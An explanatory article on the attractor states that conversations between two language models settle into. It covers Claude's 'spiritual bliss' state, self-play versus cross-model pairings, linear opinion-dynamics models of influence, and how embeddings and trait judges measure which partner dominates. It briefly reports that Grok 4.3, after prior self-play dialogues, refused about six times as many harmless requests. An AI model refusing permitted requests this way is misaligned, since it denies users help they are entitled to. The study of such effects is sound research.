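# Pairing different language models to find out which one drives their conversation

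## What happens when two language models talk with no task, and why does it matter who caused it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to continue conversations between a user and an assistant by writing the assistant's part. The user does not have to be a person. A researcher can put a second model in the user's place, give neither model a task, and let them exchange dozens of messages.

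Many conversations between two language models with no task settle into a recognisable state, such as an exchange of blessings, an endlessly revised checklist or a goodbye that never finishes. By then the two sides often write much alike, which is easy to explain if they are copies of one model but harder if they are different models. One model may have influenced the other, both may have adapted, or each may have been likely to end up there with any partner. The same final transcript can fit any of these explanations.

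### The conversation loop

The set-up takes only a short program. The writer of *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, who tried it over a weekend, built a harness that links two instances (running copies of a model) so that each one's output feeds the other. In outline it works like this:

1. The researcher gives both models a short instruction, such as "You have complete freedom", and supplies a first message, often just "Hello!".
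2. The first model replies. The program stores the reply in two separate histories: as the assistant's message in the first model's history, and as the user's message in the second model's.
3. The second model receives its own history and replies. The program again stores the reply twice, with the labels the other way round.
4. The program sends the first model its whole history, now one exchange longer, and the cycle repeats up to a set number of turns.

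Each model therefore works from a record in which it is the assistant and its partner is a user, which can mislead it about who it is talking to. In February 2026 a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, published *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a catalogue of such conversations. One commenter reported that Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, two of the smaller Claude models, often don't accept that their partner is another Claude unless a system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of the history) explains the situation. In one run from the catalogue, an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been the human all along.

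The loop also has no person to change the subject, and after the opening every message responds to earlier model output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a leaning too slight to notice in a single answer can grow out of control when a model keeps building on its own output. As an invented example, if each message contained 5 per cent more of some theme than the one before, after sixty such steps a message would contain almost nineteen times as much of it. Real growth must level off eventually, since a message can hold only so much of any theme.

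In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), researchers started two models of similar capacity from various seed sentences, with no shared memory. Even without system instructions, many of the conversations became repetitive, and from then on both models kept producing similar text. The researchers capped each reply at 50 tokens, a few dozen words, which often cut sentences off in the middle, and they caution that longer replies might repeat differently.

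### Terms

Self-play is a conversation between two instances of the same model. Mixed-play, or a cross-model pairing, is a conversation between two different models. An attractor is a state of topic, tone or form that conversations settle into from many different starts, much as marbles released anywhere in a bowl come to rest at the bottom. The word comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A single conversation that ends in silence doesn't show that silence is an attractor, because conversations with many different starts would have to end that way.

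A model's endpoint is what its messages are like at the end of a conversation. A researcher can describe it by features of the text, such as how many emoji it contains, or by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged debates among seven models, turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers, and took each model's final message as its endpoint. With embeddings, a researcher can measure how alike two models came to sound by the distance between their endpoints.

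### The "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in May 2025, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for its model Claude Opus 4. The company had connected two instances of the model with minimal prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, commonly with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages made of empty space.

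Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" occurred in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" occurred in all but one, 54 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 per cent of conversations but averaged 15 per conversation, because a single transcript contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total. The share of conversations that show a feature is therefore a safer guide than the average for judging whether a state is an attractor.

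The instances reached the final state partly because they had no way to leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and the gratitude but before the spiritual stage. The same state also appeared in Anthropic's automated audits, which gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached it within 50 turns, in one case while the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

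### Other models settle elsewhere

Later Claude models behave differently under much the same conditions. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had each of several models talk to itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, using variants of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the main results as percentages of conversations. A dash means that Anthropic gave no percentage in its discussion.

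| Model | Leading topic | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | how far the exchange is a performance (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

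Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5 per cent of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2. Anthropic describes the differences as distinct "personalities", but leaves open whether they are more than stylistic habits from training.

By Anthropic's count, the bliss state disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward, but *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study ran self-play conversations of 60 messages with seven models, five conversations for most of them, and used a model to assign each stretch of conversation to one of six phases. Sonnet 4.5 reached the last two phases, which the paper counts as spiritual bliss, within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. The results may conflict partly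 because the paper's final phase, "symbolic compression", could include the bare emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts separately. The opening prompts also differed. A claim that a model "has" a given attractor therefore depends on the prompt and on the rule for recognising the state.

They also found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, from three other developers, reached the bliss state. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

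The MATS catalogue describes states that aren't spiritual. It paired each model with a copy of itself for 30 turns, using five opening prompts such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?". Conversations between two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turn into procedures that the instances refine endlessly. A requested conversation about climbing started normally but ended in a loop. Even with a system prompt that forbade designing systems, the instances had produced a full branching decision procedure by turn 22. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast drifts into word play, combining physics terms and slang in coinages such as "HYPERBIGBANG". OLMo, a family of open models, has no single signature. Its conversations cover varied topics, and some end in looping farewells. Such a model has no clear endpoint of its own against which to judge a partner's influence.

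Five conversations per model is a small sample, and readers of the catalogue raised fair doubts. One pointed out that the Opus 4.5 instances wrote from the start as if both sides were AI systems, which suggests that the author may have used a more informative system prompt than the stated "You are a helpful assistant". Another found all the openings "vaguely hippie-ish". Their tone could well explain some of what different models have in common, though it cannot explain why the same opening leads one model to engineering and another to word salad. When two different models are paired, such an opening could push both in the same direction, and an observer might wrongly credit one of them with leading the other.

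### Three explanations for a shared state

Suppose that model A ends up writing devotional verse when it talks to a copy of itself, and model B ends up writing checklists when it does the same. If both end up writing verse when they talk to each other, this looks like dominance, in which one model moves the other towards its own self-play endpoint and moves less itself. If they instead ended somewhere in between, say with a checklist for meditation that neither would have produced in self-play, it would be better described as mutual accommodation, in which both models move towards each other by similar amounts.

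Now suppose that both models end in verse when they talk to copies of themselves. Their joint verse then shows a common tendency rather than influence or compromise, because both would have drifted that way with any partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both reached the bliss state in the self-play runs of Lopez-Sola and colleagues. If the two talked to each other and ended up discussing cosmic unity, an observer who knew Claude's reputation would probably credit Claude without good reason.

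More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The loop may lead both models to shorten their messages, while one of them also adopts the other's vocabulary. The answer to who moved would then be different for length and for wording. The MATS catalogue includes a few conversations between different models that wind down to silence, and any of the three explanations might fit that ending.

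The distinction matters in practice because developers increasingly run models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and pass their output to other model calls. Ko and Geiping list research and policy making among the open-ended uses. Where a conversation settles can also affect what a model does next. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished self-play dialogues in the models' histories and then sent them harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, though only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. A dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the gain in safety, and long conversation of any kind may be enough.

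Each explanation calls for a different response from an operator who has to predict or change how a mixed group of agents behaves. Under dominance, testing each model alone will mislead the operator about the weaker one, whose behaviour depends on which model it is paired with. The operator should find the stronger model and replace it or change its instructions, and should expect that adding one such model could shift the others. Under mutual accommodation, the operator has to test the actual combinations, because the outcome depends on both models and changing either one will only partly change the result. Under common tendency, self-play tests predict the group's behaviour fairly well, but the shared drift won't be prevented by mixing models from different developers or by replacing one model with another that has the same tendency. The operator would have to change something the models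 share, such as the opening instruction, the absence of a task or the lack of a way to stop.

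## Why can a pairing of different models show what a model talking to itself cannot?

Self-play, in which a model talks to a copy of itself, shows where the model ends up but not how much its partner influences it. A model that mostly ignores its partner and one that follows its partner closely can both end up writing devotional verse. The difference shows only when the partner tends toward something else, because the model then can't both continue in its own direction and follow its partner's.

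A mixed conversation isn't enough by itself either. If it starts with "Hello!" and ends in verse, both models have moved far from the opening, but some of that movement would have happened with any partner. Where each model ends up when it talks to itself shows how much. The test therefore needs conversations of A with A, B with B, and A with B. A short calculation shows what a researcher can infer from them.

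### Two partners who adjust to each other

Suppose that a single number describes each message, from 0 for pure verse to 10 for pure checklist. Each model has a resting point h on this scale, to which it tends to return, and an accommodation weight w, from 0 to 1, for how far its position depends on its partner's. Once the conversation has settled, model A's position x_A is an average of its own resting point and B's position:

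x_A = (1 − w_A)h_A + w_A x_B

Model B follows the same rule with the letters exchanged. If w_A is 0, A stays at its resting point. If w_A is 0.5, A ends halfway between its resting point and B's position. B also adjusts to A, so the endpoints are the two values that satisfy both equations.

The rule comes from research on how people change their minds. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) described a group whose members first form opinions from outside conditions, such as their own characteristics. In every later period, each member combines their own previous opinion, the other members' previous opinions, and the outside conditions. Older models only averaged the members' opinions, and Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) point out in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity* that everyone in such a model must end up agreeing. In Friedkin and Johnsen's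 model, two people can influence each other and still differ at the end because the outside conditions never stop affecting their opinions.

In the version that Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) set out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, each member also has its own susceptibility. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) traces the anchor to factors that influenced the group in the past. For a language model, the obvious candidates for these factors are its training and its standing instructions.

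A model's accommodation weight is not quite its susceptibility, because its history contains its own earlier messages as well as its partner's. Let s be the susceptibility, p the share of it that goes to the partner's last message, and 1 − p the share that goes to the model's own. Solving for the settled state gives:

w = sp / (1 − s(1 − p))

Friedkin and Johnsen derived this fraction for a person whose partner's opinion never changes. The person's opinion then moves, in total, by a constant share w of the initial gap between the two opinions.

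### What self-play hides

In self-play, both copies have the same resting point h and the same weight w, and they settle at the same position x, so the equation becomes x = (1 − w)h + wx. Subtracting wx from both sides leaves (1 − w)x = (1 − w)h, so x = h for every weight below 1. Because this result doesn't depend on w, we can learn the model's resting point exactly from self-play, but not how easily a different partner could move it.

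The path that the conversation takes to its endpoint does not reveal the weight either. Two models with the same susceptibility of 0.8 can have different accommodation weights. If one divides its susceptibility equally between its own last message and its partner's, its weight is 0.67. If the other gives nine-tenths to its own message, its weight is 0.29. When two copies of either model start from the same position, their messages have the same value, so the division makes no difference. Both models close a fifth of the remaining distance in each round and follow identical paths, although a different model would move the first more than twice as far as the second.

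Giving the copies different roles is not enough to reveal the weight. Ko and Geiping put the two copies on opposite sides of a debate, and averaged over the sides when they measured how well the models' endpoints separate. Suppose the supporter's resting point is 4 and the opponent's is 6. With a weight of 0 the copies end at 4 and 6, and with a weight of 0.5 they end at 4.67 and 5.33, so the average is 5 either way. The gap between the copies does depend on the weight, but to use it a researcher would have to know where each role would rest without an opponent, which self-play does not show.

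### Three pairings

Now let A rest at 0 (verse) and B at 10 (checklists). Solving the two equations together gives:

x_B = 10(1 − w_B) / (1 − w_A w_B), and x_A = w_A x_B

The table works this out for two choices of weights, and adds a pair in which both models rest at 0.

| Explanation | Resting points | Weights (A, B) | Endpoints (A, B) | A moved | B moved | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
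| Dominance by A | 0 and 10 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.48, 2.38 | 0.48 | 7.62 | 1.90 |
| Mutual accommodation | 0 and 10 | 0.68, 0.68 | 4.05, 5.95 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 1.90 |
| Common tendency | 0 and 0 | any | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B moves three-quarters of the way to A's resting point, and both models write mostly verse. With equal weights of 0.68, both models move to near the middle. In each pair, the models start from resting points 10 apart and finish 1.9 apart. A researcher who measured only how alike the two models came to sound could not tell whether one had led. Ko and Geiping make the same point about their debates, where two endpoints can come closer because both models moved equally or because one moved more.

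The self-play endpoints remove the ambiguity. Rearranging the first equation gives w_A = (x_A − h_A) / (x_B − h_A), and a researcher can observe every term on the right. For the pair that A dominates, w_A is 0.48 / 2.38, or 0.2. The same calculation for B gives 7.62 / 9.52, or 0.8. Two self-play runs and one mixed run are enough to recover both weights, if the equations are right and there is no noise.

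If both models rest at the same point, the fraction becomes 0/0 and any weights fit. The pairing then confirms that both models end up at the same point, but it can't show whether either would follow the other to a different one. Resting points that are close together are nearly as uninformative. If A rests at 0 and B at 1, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, every movement in the table shrinks to a tenth, and B's shift of 0.76 could easily disappear in the ordinary variation between runs. A useful test pairs models whose self-play endpoints are far apart.

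The conversation also has to run long enough for the models' positions to settle. Suppose A opens at 0. In the pair that A dominates, B replies at 2, A answers at 0.4 and B then moves to 2.32, which is already close to the final values. The accommodating pair settles more slowly, with B replying at 3.2 and A answering at 2.18. If the experiment stopped there, B would have moved 6.8 and A only 2.2, so whichever model spoke first would seem to dominate even though the two have equal weights.

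### When the loop creates the state

The resting point may come from the conversation itself rather than from the model. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains the bliss state as a slight spiritual leaning that the two copies amplify between them. He compares this to asking an image generator to copy a picture, then copy the copy, and so on until a slight bias has taken over the whole image.

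In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their work at Anthropic, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish largely accept this account, which Bowman finds "about right". Fish is surprised that the conversations so consistently go to this particular extreme, though not that they go to some extreme. He suggests that the spiritual leaning may be only subtly stronger than others.

A little arithmetic makes that suggestion more plausible. Score messages for spiritual language, with 0 for none, and suppose that a model always adds 1 to nine-tenths of its partner's score:

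x = 1 + 0.9y

In self-play x and y are equal, so x = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the model passed on 0.8 of its partner's score, it would reach only 5, and at 0.95 it would reach 20. Small differences in how much a model passes on produce large differences in the score two copies reach, so one theme could crowd out others that were almost as strong.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some experimental support for this kind of build-up. It gives language-model agents a numerical belief that changes by a Friedkin–Johnsen step in each round. Passing a stance through a model's text distorts it, and the distortion differs between models. Two GPT models exaggerate stances in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifts them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplifies the negative ones. The distortions moved pliable agents far from the path that theory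 predicted, but had little effect when the same models were firmly anchored to their starting beliefs. The equation also predicts this difference, because a distortion of 1 per message grows to 10 with a weight of 0.9 but only to 1.25 with a weight of 0.2.

The amplifying model can also be paired with a bland one that adds nothing of its own and returns half of whatever score it receives, so that y = 0.5x. In self-play, the amplifier ends at 10 and the bland model at 0. In the mixed pair, the amplifier's score is x = 1 + 0.45x, which gives 1.8, and the bland model's is 0.9. The bland model dominates by any measure of which model moved, because the amplifier has moved more than four-fifths of the way to the bland model's endpoint, while the bland model has moved less than a tenth of the way to the amplifier's.

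That count is correct, but the bland model didn't impose its blandness on the amplifier. The score of 10 had depended on a partner that returned the amplifier's themes at nearly full strength, and the bland model didn't do that. In the terms of the original equation, 1 + 0.9y equals 0.1 × 10 + 0.9y, so the amplifier has a resting point of 10 and an accommodation weight of 0.9. A model that reaches a striking state in self-play can therefore be easily moved by its partner. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 almost always reached spiritual bliss, but this is no evidence that Opus 4 would draw a different model into that state.

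Pairing the bland model with other partners would show that it only appeared strong. Suppose it is paired with a firm model that also reaches 10 in self-play but has a weight of only 0.2. The firm model ends at 8.9 and the bland one at 4.4. The bland model now moves more than its partner, even though that partner has the same self-play endpoint as the amplifier.

Two different models can also keep a loop going between them. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a long conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It begins with questions about whether language models have experiences and escalates to "cosmic comedy" and a universe giggling at its own reflection. In message after message, one model praises an image from the other's last message and enlarges it. A reader can't tell from this conversation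 alone whether one model led the other there or both would have ended there anyway. Pairing each of them with a bland partner would show whether the escalation requires two models that build on each other's images.

### Do real models behave like this?

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to groups of five language-model agents. The agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?", a question chosen because the models could know nothing about it. Each agent received a different starting stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and wrote a short message in each of 20 rounds. A sentiment classifier turned the messages into numbers, and the researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the changes from round to round.

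When all five agents ran on the same model, average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. The researchers could estimate weights in these groups because, unlike in ordinary self-play, the copies began with different stances. In a group of five different models, Mistral Large instead had the lowest susceptibility, 0.86, and GPT-4o mini's was almost 1. Influence between some pairs in the mixed group also went only one way. For example, DeepSeek V3 gave two-thirds of its weight to Mistral Large, which gave it none.

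This is a reason not to use same-model groups to predict which model will yield in a mixed group, but it is weak evidence about the particular models. There was only one mixed group, with one assignment of stances, so DeepSeek V3's behaviour can't be separated from the effect of being the only strongly positive agent. He and colleagues say that other starting stances might give other patterns. The fit for each model uses only 19 round-to-round changes. The prompt also told every agent to combine the others' messages with its own previous opinions, which largely explains why susceptibility was high everywhere.

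### What the explanations predict across several pairings

A single pairing can be misleading, as the bland model shows. If a model's weight is a property of that model, it should be the same with every partner, which makes the account testable. Seven models form 21 pairs with 42 endpoints, and one weight per model has to fit all 42.

| Explanation | Model A across its partners | A's partners | Evidence against it |
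|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by A | Stays near its self-play endpoint each time | Each moves towards A's endpoint, and further than A moves towards theirs | A moves further than some of its partners |
| Mutual accommodation | Ends partway to each partner's endpoint, so in a different place each time | Each moves towards A by a similar amount | One side does most of the moving |
| Common tendency | Reaches the shared state with every partner that has the same tendency | Each already reaches that state in self-play | A partner reaches the state with A but not in self-play |
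| A loop that needs two amplifiers | Keeps its self-play state with other amplifiers and loses it with bland partners | Bland partners hardly move with A but give way to firmer models | A keeps the state with a bland partner |

The linear model also predicts that the models should form a consistent ranking, because whichever partner has the lower weight moves a smaller share of the distance. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A should dominate C. Ko and Geiping tested every pairing among six of their models, and the 15 results contain no exception. If each result were a coin toss, results this consistent would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. However, two of the 15 differences are close to zero. Any theory that gives each model a single strength would also predict a ranking, whether or not the influence is linear.

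### Where a linear model may fail

In a linear model, a partner's pull grows in proportion to its distance, so the more two people disagree, the more strongly they attract each other. Bizyaeva and colleagues consider this paradoxical for opinions. Some later models cut the connection between people whose opinions differ by more than a threshold. If A and B rest 10 apart and each ignores a partner more than 6 away, neither will move and both will look immovable, though either might still follow a partner only 4 away. A weight measured with one partner would then not predict the weight with another.

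A model can also change its behaviour partway through a conversation. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes a first self-play run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which seven messages drifted towards the usual repetition. In the eighth, one instance remarked that the two had "lock[ed] into phase" and proposed that they write a story together. The bliss conversations have turning points too. Clara Collier, one of Bowman and Fish's interviewers, objected that a self-reinforcing loop should become ever more manic, whereas these conversations calm down into near-silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases. On a single scale, the linear model with a fixed weight cannot rise to a peak and then subside.

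Some models may have more than one resting point. Bizyaeva and colleagues show that if influence levels off, the same group can settle into any of several stable patterns, and a small push at the right moment decides which. Suppose each copy of a model responds to its partner by the rule x = tanh(2y), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Two copies that start slightly above zero settle near 0.96, and two that start slightly below settle near −0.96. The average over many runs would be about 0, although no conversation ended there. A partner that only gave a small push early on would seem to have moved the model a very long way. OLMo may be such a model, since its self-play conversations end in many different ways.

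Finally, a mixed pair may reach a state that neither model reaches alone. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that final positions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model are weighted averages of the anchors, so a linear pair cannot leave the range between its resting points. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it and performed a "rite of encoding". This looks new, but it could be a mixture of the two models' habits. Grok coins physics-flavoured words in self-play, and Claude was the first to make solemn vows. If the vocabulary comes mostly from one model and the tone mostly from the other, the conversation will resemble neither model's self-play, even though each feature stays within the range between the two models.

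Ko and Geiping's measurements leave the same doubt. Their models typically moved sideways off the line between the two self-play endpoints, by about 0.8 of its length. Different weights for different features or ordinary variation between conversations could produce some of this movement. Better evidence for a state that belongs to the pair would be a feature that repeatedly ends outside the range of the two models' self-play values, such as vows appearing more often in mixed conversations than in either model's self-play.

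## How is each partner's movement measured?

One number per message was enough for the verse and checklist calculation, but real messages differ in topic, tone, vocabulary and layout all at once. Ko and Geiping therefore treat each message's embedding as a point in space and measure how far the points move. They also have a language model score particular traits, such as flattery. Each method has weaknesses that can change which partner looks stronger.

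### From messages to endpoints

Their debates last 20 turns and cover 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. For each topic, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Model A debates a copy of itself, B debates a copy of itself, and A debates B, all from the same neutral opening.
2. The researchers embed every message.
3. They subtract the average embedding of all messages on that topic.
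4. They take the endpoints: s_A and s_B from self-play, and m_A and m_B from mixed-play.
5. They measure movement within the topic, and only then average over topics.

Step 3 subtracts the topic average, which removes what all messages about zoos, for example, have in common, so researchers can compare an endpoint on zoos with one on the death penalty. The subtraction doesn't change the measures of movement, because they depend only on differences between endpoints on the same topic, and the topic average cancels out of those differences.

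The order of averaging in step 5 matters much more. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before measuring, the mean contraction rose from 23.6 to 44.0 per cent, and the ranking of the two partners reversed in 7 of 17 pairings.

The paper's plots reduce the 384 dimensions to two, which gives a useful impression but makes measured distances unreliable. In a repeat with a second embedding model, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron ended 15 per cent closer together in the full space but 5 per cent further apart in the two-dimensional one.

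### Pull, dominance, contraction and drift

Imagine a straight line from A's self-play endpoint to B's. Partnerward pull is the fraction of that line that A covers in mixed-play:

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The first bracket is A's movement, and the second is the direction toward its partner. The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and the vertical bars mean length. A pull of 0 means A moved no closer to B's endpoint along the line, 1 means it went the whole way, and a negative value means it moved away. Swapping A and B gives B's pull, α_B.

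The other three measures build on the same endpoints:

- Dominance of A over B = α_B − α_A. It is positive when B moves further towards A than A moves towards B.
- Contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|. It is positive when the two models end closer together than their self-play endpoints are.
- Off-axis drift of A = |(m_A − s_A) − α_A(s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|. It is the part of A's movement left over after the pull, as a fraction of the line's length.

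Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The self-play endpoints are (0, 0) for A and (10, 0) for B, and the mixed-play endpoints are (1, 2) and (4, 2).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pull on A | (1 × 10 + 2 × 0) / 100 | 0.1 |
| Pull on B | (−6 × −10 + 2 × 0) / 100 | 0.6 |
| Dominance of A over B | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contraction | 1 − 3/10 | 0.7 |
| Off-axis drift of A | 2/10 | 0.2 |
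| Off-axis drift of B | 2/10 | 0.2 |

B covered six-tenths of the line and A one-tenth, so A dominated. Both models also moved 2 units off the line in the same direction, but off-axis drift records only the distance. If B had ended at (4, −2), its pull, the dominance score and both drifts would be unchanged, but the models would have finished 5 apart instead of 3, and contraction would be 0.5. To tell whether two models drifted together, a researcher also has to compare the directions of their drifts.

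Pull is not the same as the accommodation weight. The weight compares A's movement with where B actually ended, while pull compares it with where B ends in self-play. Along the line in this example, A moved 1 and B finished at 4, so A's weight is 1/4, or 0.25. B's is 6/9, or 0.67. In the linear model the two quantities are related by

α_A = w_A(1 − w_B) / (1 − w_A w_B)

A's pull therefore depends on B's weight too. With a partner that never moved, the same A would show a pull of 0.25 instead of 0.1, so a model can look firm just because its partners move easily. The dominance score is more reliable here because it equals (w_B − w_A) / (1 − w_A w_B), which always favours the model with the lower weight.

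### Trait transfer

A pull of 0.6 gives no idea of what changed in the writing. For that, Ko and Geiping had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge each message on a list of traits. Trait transfer from A to B is then

τ = (B's average score with A) − (B's average score in self-play)

Flattery, for example, means praise for the partner or the conversation. If B averages 0.25 for flattery with its own copy and 0.45 with A, the transfer is 0.20. Averaging the transfer over all of A's partners gives A's outgoing influence on that trait. A second version measures growth by taking the change in B's score from turns 1–3 to turns 18–20 with A and subtracting the change over the same turns in self-play. This distinguishes a partner that makes B gradually more flattering from one that B flatters from the start.

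Transfer can be positive even if B hasn't moved towards A. If A scores only 0.10 for flattery, B has become more flattering than either model is in self-play. If A scores 0.65, B has moved half the distance to A's score, and this fraction is the pull formula applied to a single trait.

The leading partner can also differ between traits. Claude Haiku's partners adopted its boldface and its talk of ending the conversation, but Gemini moved toward Qwen in its expressions of appreciation. A claim that one model dominated another therefore needs to specify the trait.

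For some traits, a model's score depends on its partner by definition. For example, the judge rates agreement by comparing a message with the one before it. A model that keeps repeating the same opinion will score higher on agreement with a partner that shares it, even though it behaves the same way with any partner.

### What judges and embeddings miss

A judge scores only the traits on its list, so it would miss a habit that nobody had thought to define, such as writing covenants. If the judge always overrates B's flattery by the same amount, the error appears in both terms of the formula and cancels. Errors that depend on B's partner don't cancel. For example, if B copies A's bold headings and the judge mistakes bold type for forceful argument, the change in layout will count as A making B more forceful.

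Embeddings capture all aspects of a text together, but they mostly reflect meaning and can miss repetition. As the debates went on, the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models reused more and more of their wording from one turn to the next. Their scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, while the similarity of successive embeddings often stayed flat or fell. Embeddings might therefore barely register a conversation stuck in a loop of near-identical thanks.

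Embeddings can miss disagreement too. In Grok's debates, the two sides' embeddings became similar while their positions remained opposed, probably because the messages shared a topic and style. Ko and Geiping measured positions separately by asking each model, after every turn, to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. These ratings are self-reports, and a model told to support free college may be giving the ratings that fit its role.

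The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. Contraction followed the same general pattern across pairs with the second embedding model, which uses 768 numbers. However, Ko and Geiping report this comparison only for contraction, and dominance could be more sensitive to this choice.

### Why a variable model looks easy to move

A model's final message varies from run to run, even with the same partner and topic. This matters because the pull formula uses s_A twice, as the start of A's movement and as one end of the line to B.

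Suppose that A's endpoints average (0, 0), B always ends at (10, 0), and B has no effect on A. A ends the mixed conversation at its average, but its one self-play run ended, by chance, at (0, 5). A's apparent movement is then (0, −5) and the line to B is (10, −5), which gives a pull of 25/125, or 0.2. If the self-play run had ended at (0, −5), the pull would also be 0.2. A sideways error in either direction makes A's return to its average look like movement towards B.

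The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let c_A and c_B be the models' average self-play endpoints, and write each endpoint as an average plus an independent random error: s_A = c_A + e_A, s_B = c_B + e_B and, for a model that isn't pulled at all, m_A = c_A + e′_A. The top of the pull formula becomes

(e′_A − e_A) · (c_B − c_A + e_B − e_A)

Over many runs, the product of two different errors averages zero, and so does the product of an error and a constant. Only e_A · e_A survives. Its average is W_A, A's run-to-run variance. The bottom of the formula averages d², the mean squared distance between A's self-play runs and B's, which equals |c_B − c_A|² + W_A + W_B. An unmoved model therefore scores about

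α_A ≈ W_A / d²

The approximation needs many dimensions, so that most of the error is perpendicular to the line between A and B. On a single scale, the bias can be negative. If A rests at 0 and B at 10, and A's self-play run ended at −5 or 5, an unmoved A would score 0.33 or −1, which average to −0.33. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so their bias is likely to be positive.

For a model A with true pull t_A and run-to-run variance W_A, the formula gives about (t_A|c_B − c_A|² + W_A) / d², where c_A and c_B are the models' average endpoints. Suppose the true pulls are 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, as in the worked example, and the average endpoints are 10 apart. If A has a run-to-run variance of 60 and B has none, d² is 160. A then scores (10 + 60)/160, or 0.44, and B scores 60/160, or 0.38. B's lower score makes it look dominant in the test, although A actually dominates.

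Ko and Geiping's figures suggest that the problem could be large. The variance of Nemotron's self-play endpoints is about two-thirds of the mean squared distance between Nemotron and Gemini Flash, and the variance of Gemini Flash's is about an eighth of that distance. If all this variance came from differences between runs, Nemotron would score about 0.67 in that pairing even if its partner hadn't moved it, and Gemini Flash would score about 0.13. The real biases are probably smaller, because the variance is measured across topics and some of it must come from differences between topics. Ko and Geiping repeated only selected self-play settings, with three random seeds each, so the two sources are hard to separate.

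GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron had the most variable endpoints in the mixed debates and also came out as the easiest to move, a pattern the bias would produce. But the bias can't explain why Claude Haiku came out as the hardest to move, since Haiku's endpoints vary more than those of three other models.

Noise affects the other measures differently. Two unmoved models show a contraction of about zero, because the distances before and after are equally noisy. But noise makes real contraction look smaller. In the example with a variance of 60, a true contraction of 0.7 would measure about 0.34. Averaging over 20 topics first would remove most of this noise, which may partly explain why Ko and Geiping's contraction nearly doubled when they did so. They argue that the higher figure is an overstatement because averaging hides real differences between topics. If noise is the main cause of the increase,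 the lower figure is an understatement, and some of the seven reversals of dominance may be corrections. Several runs per topic would show which explanation is right.

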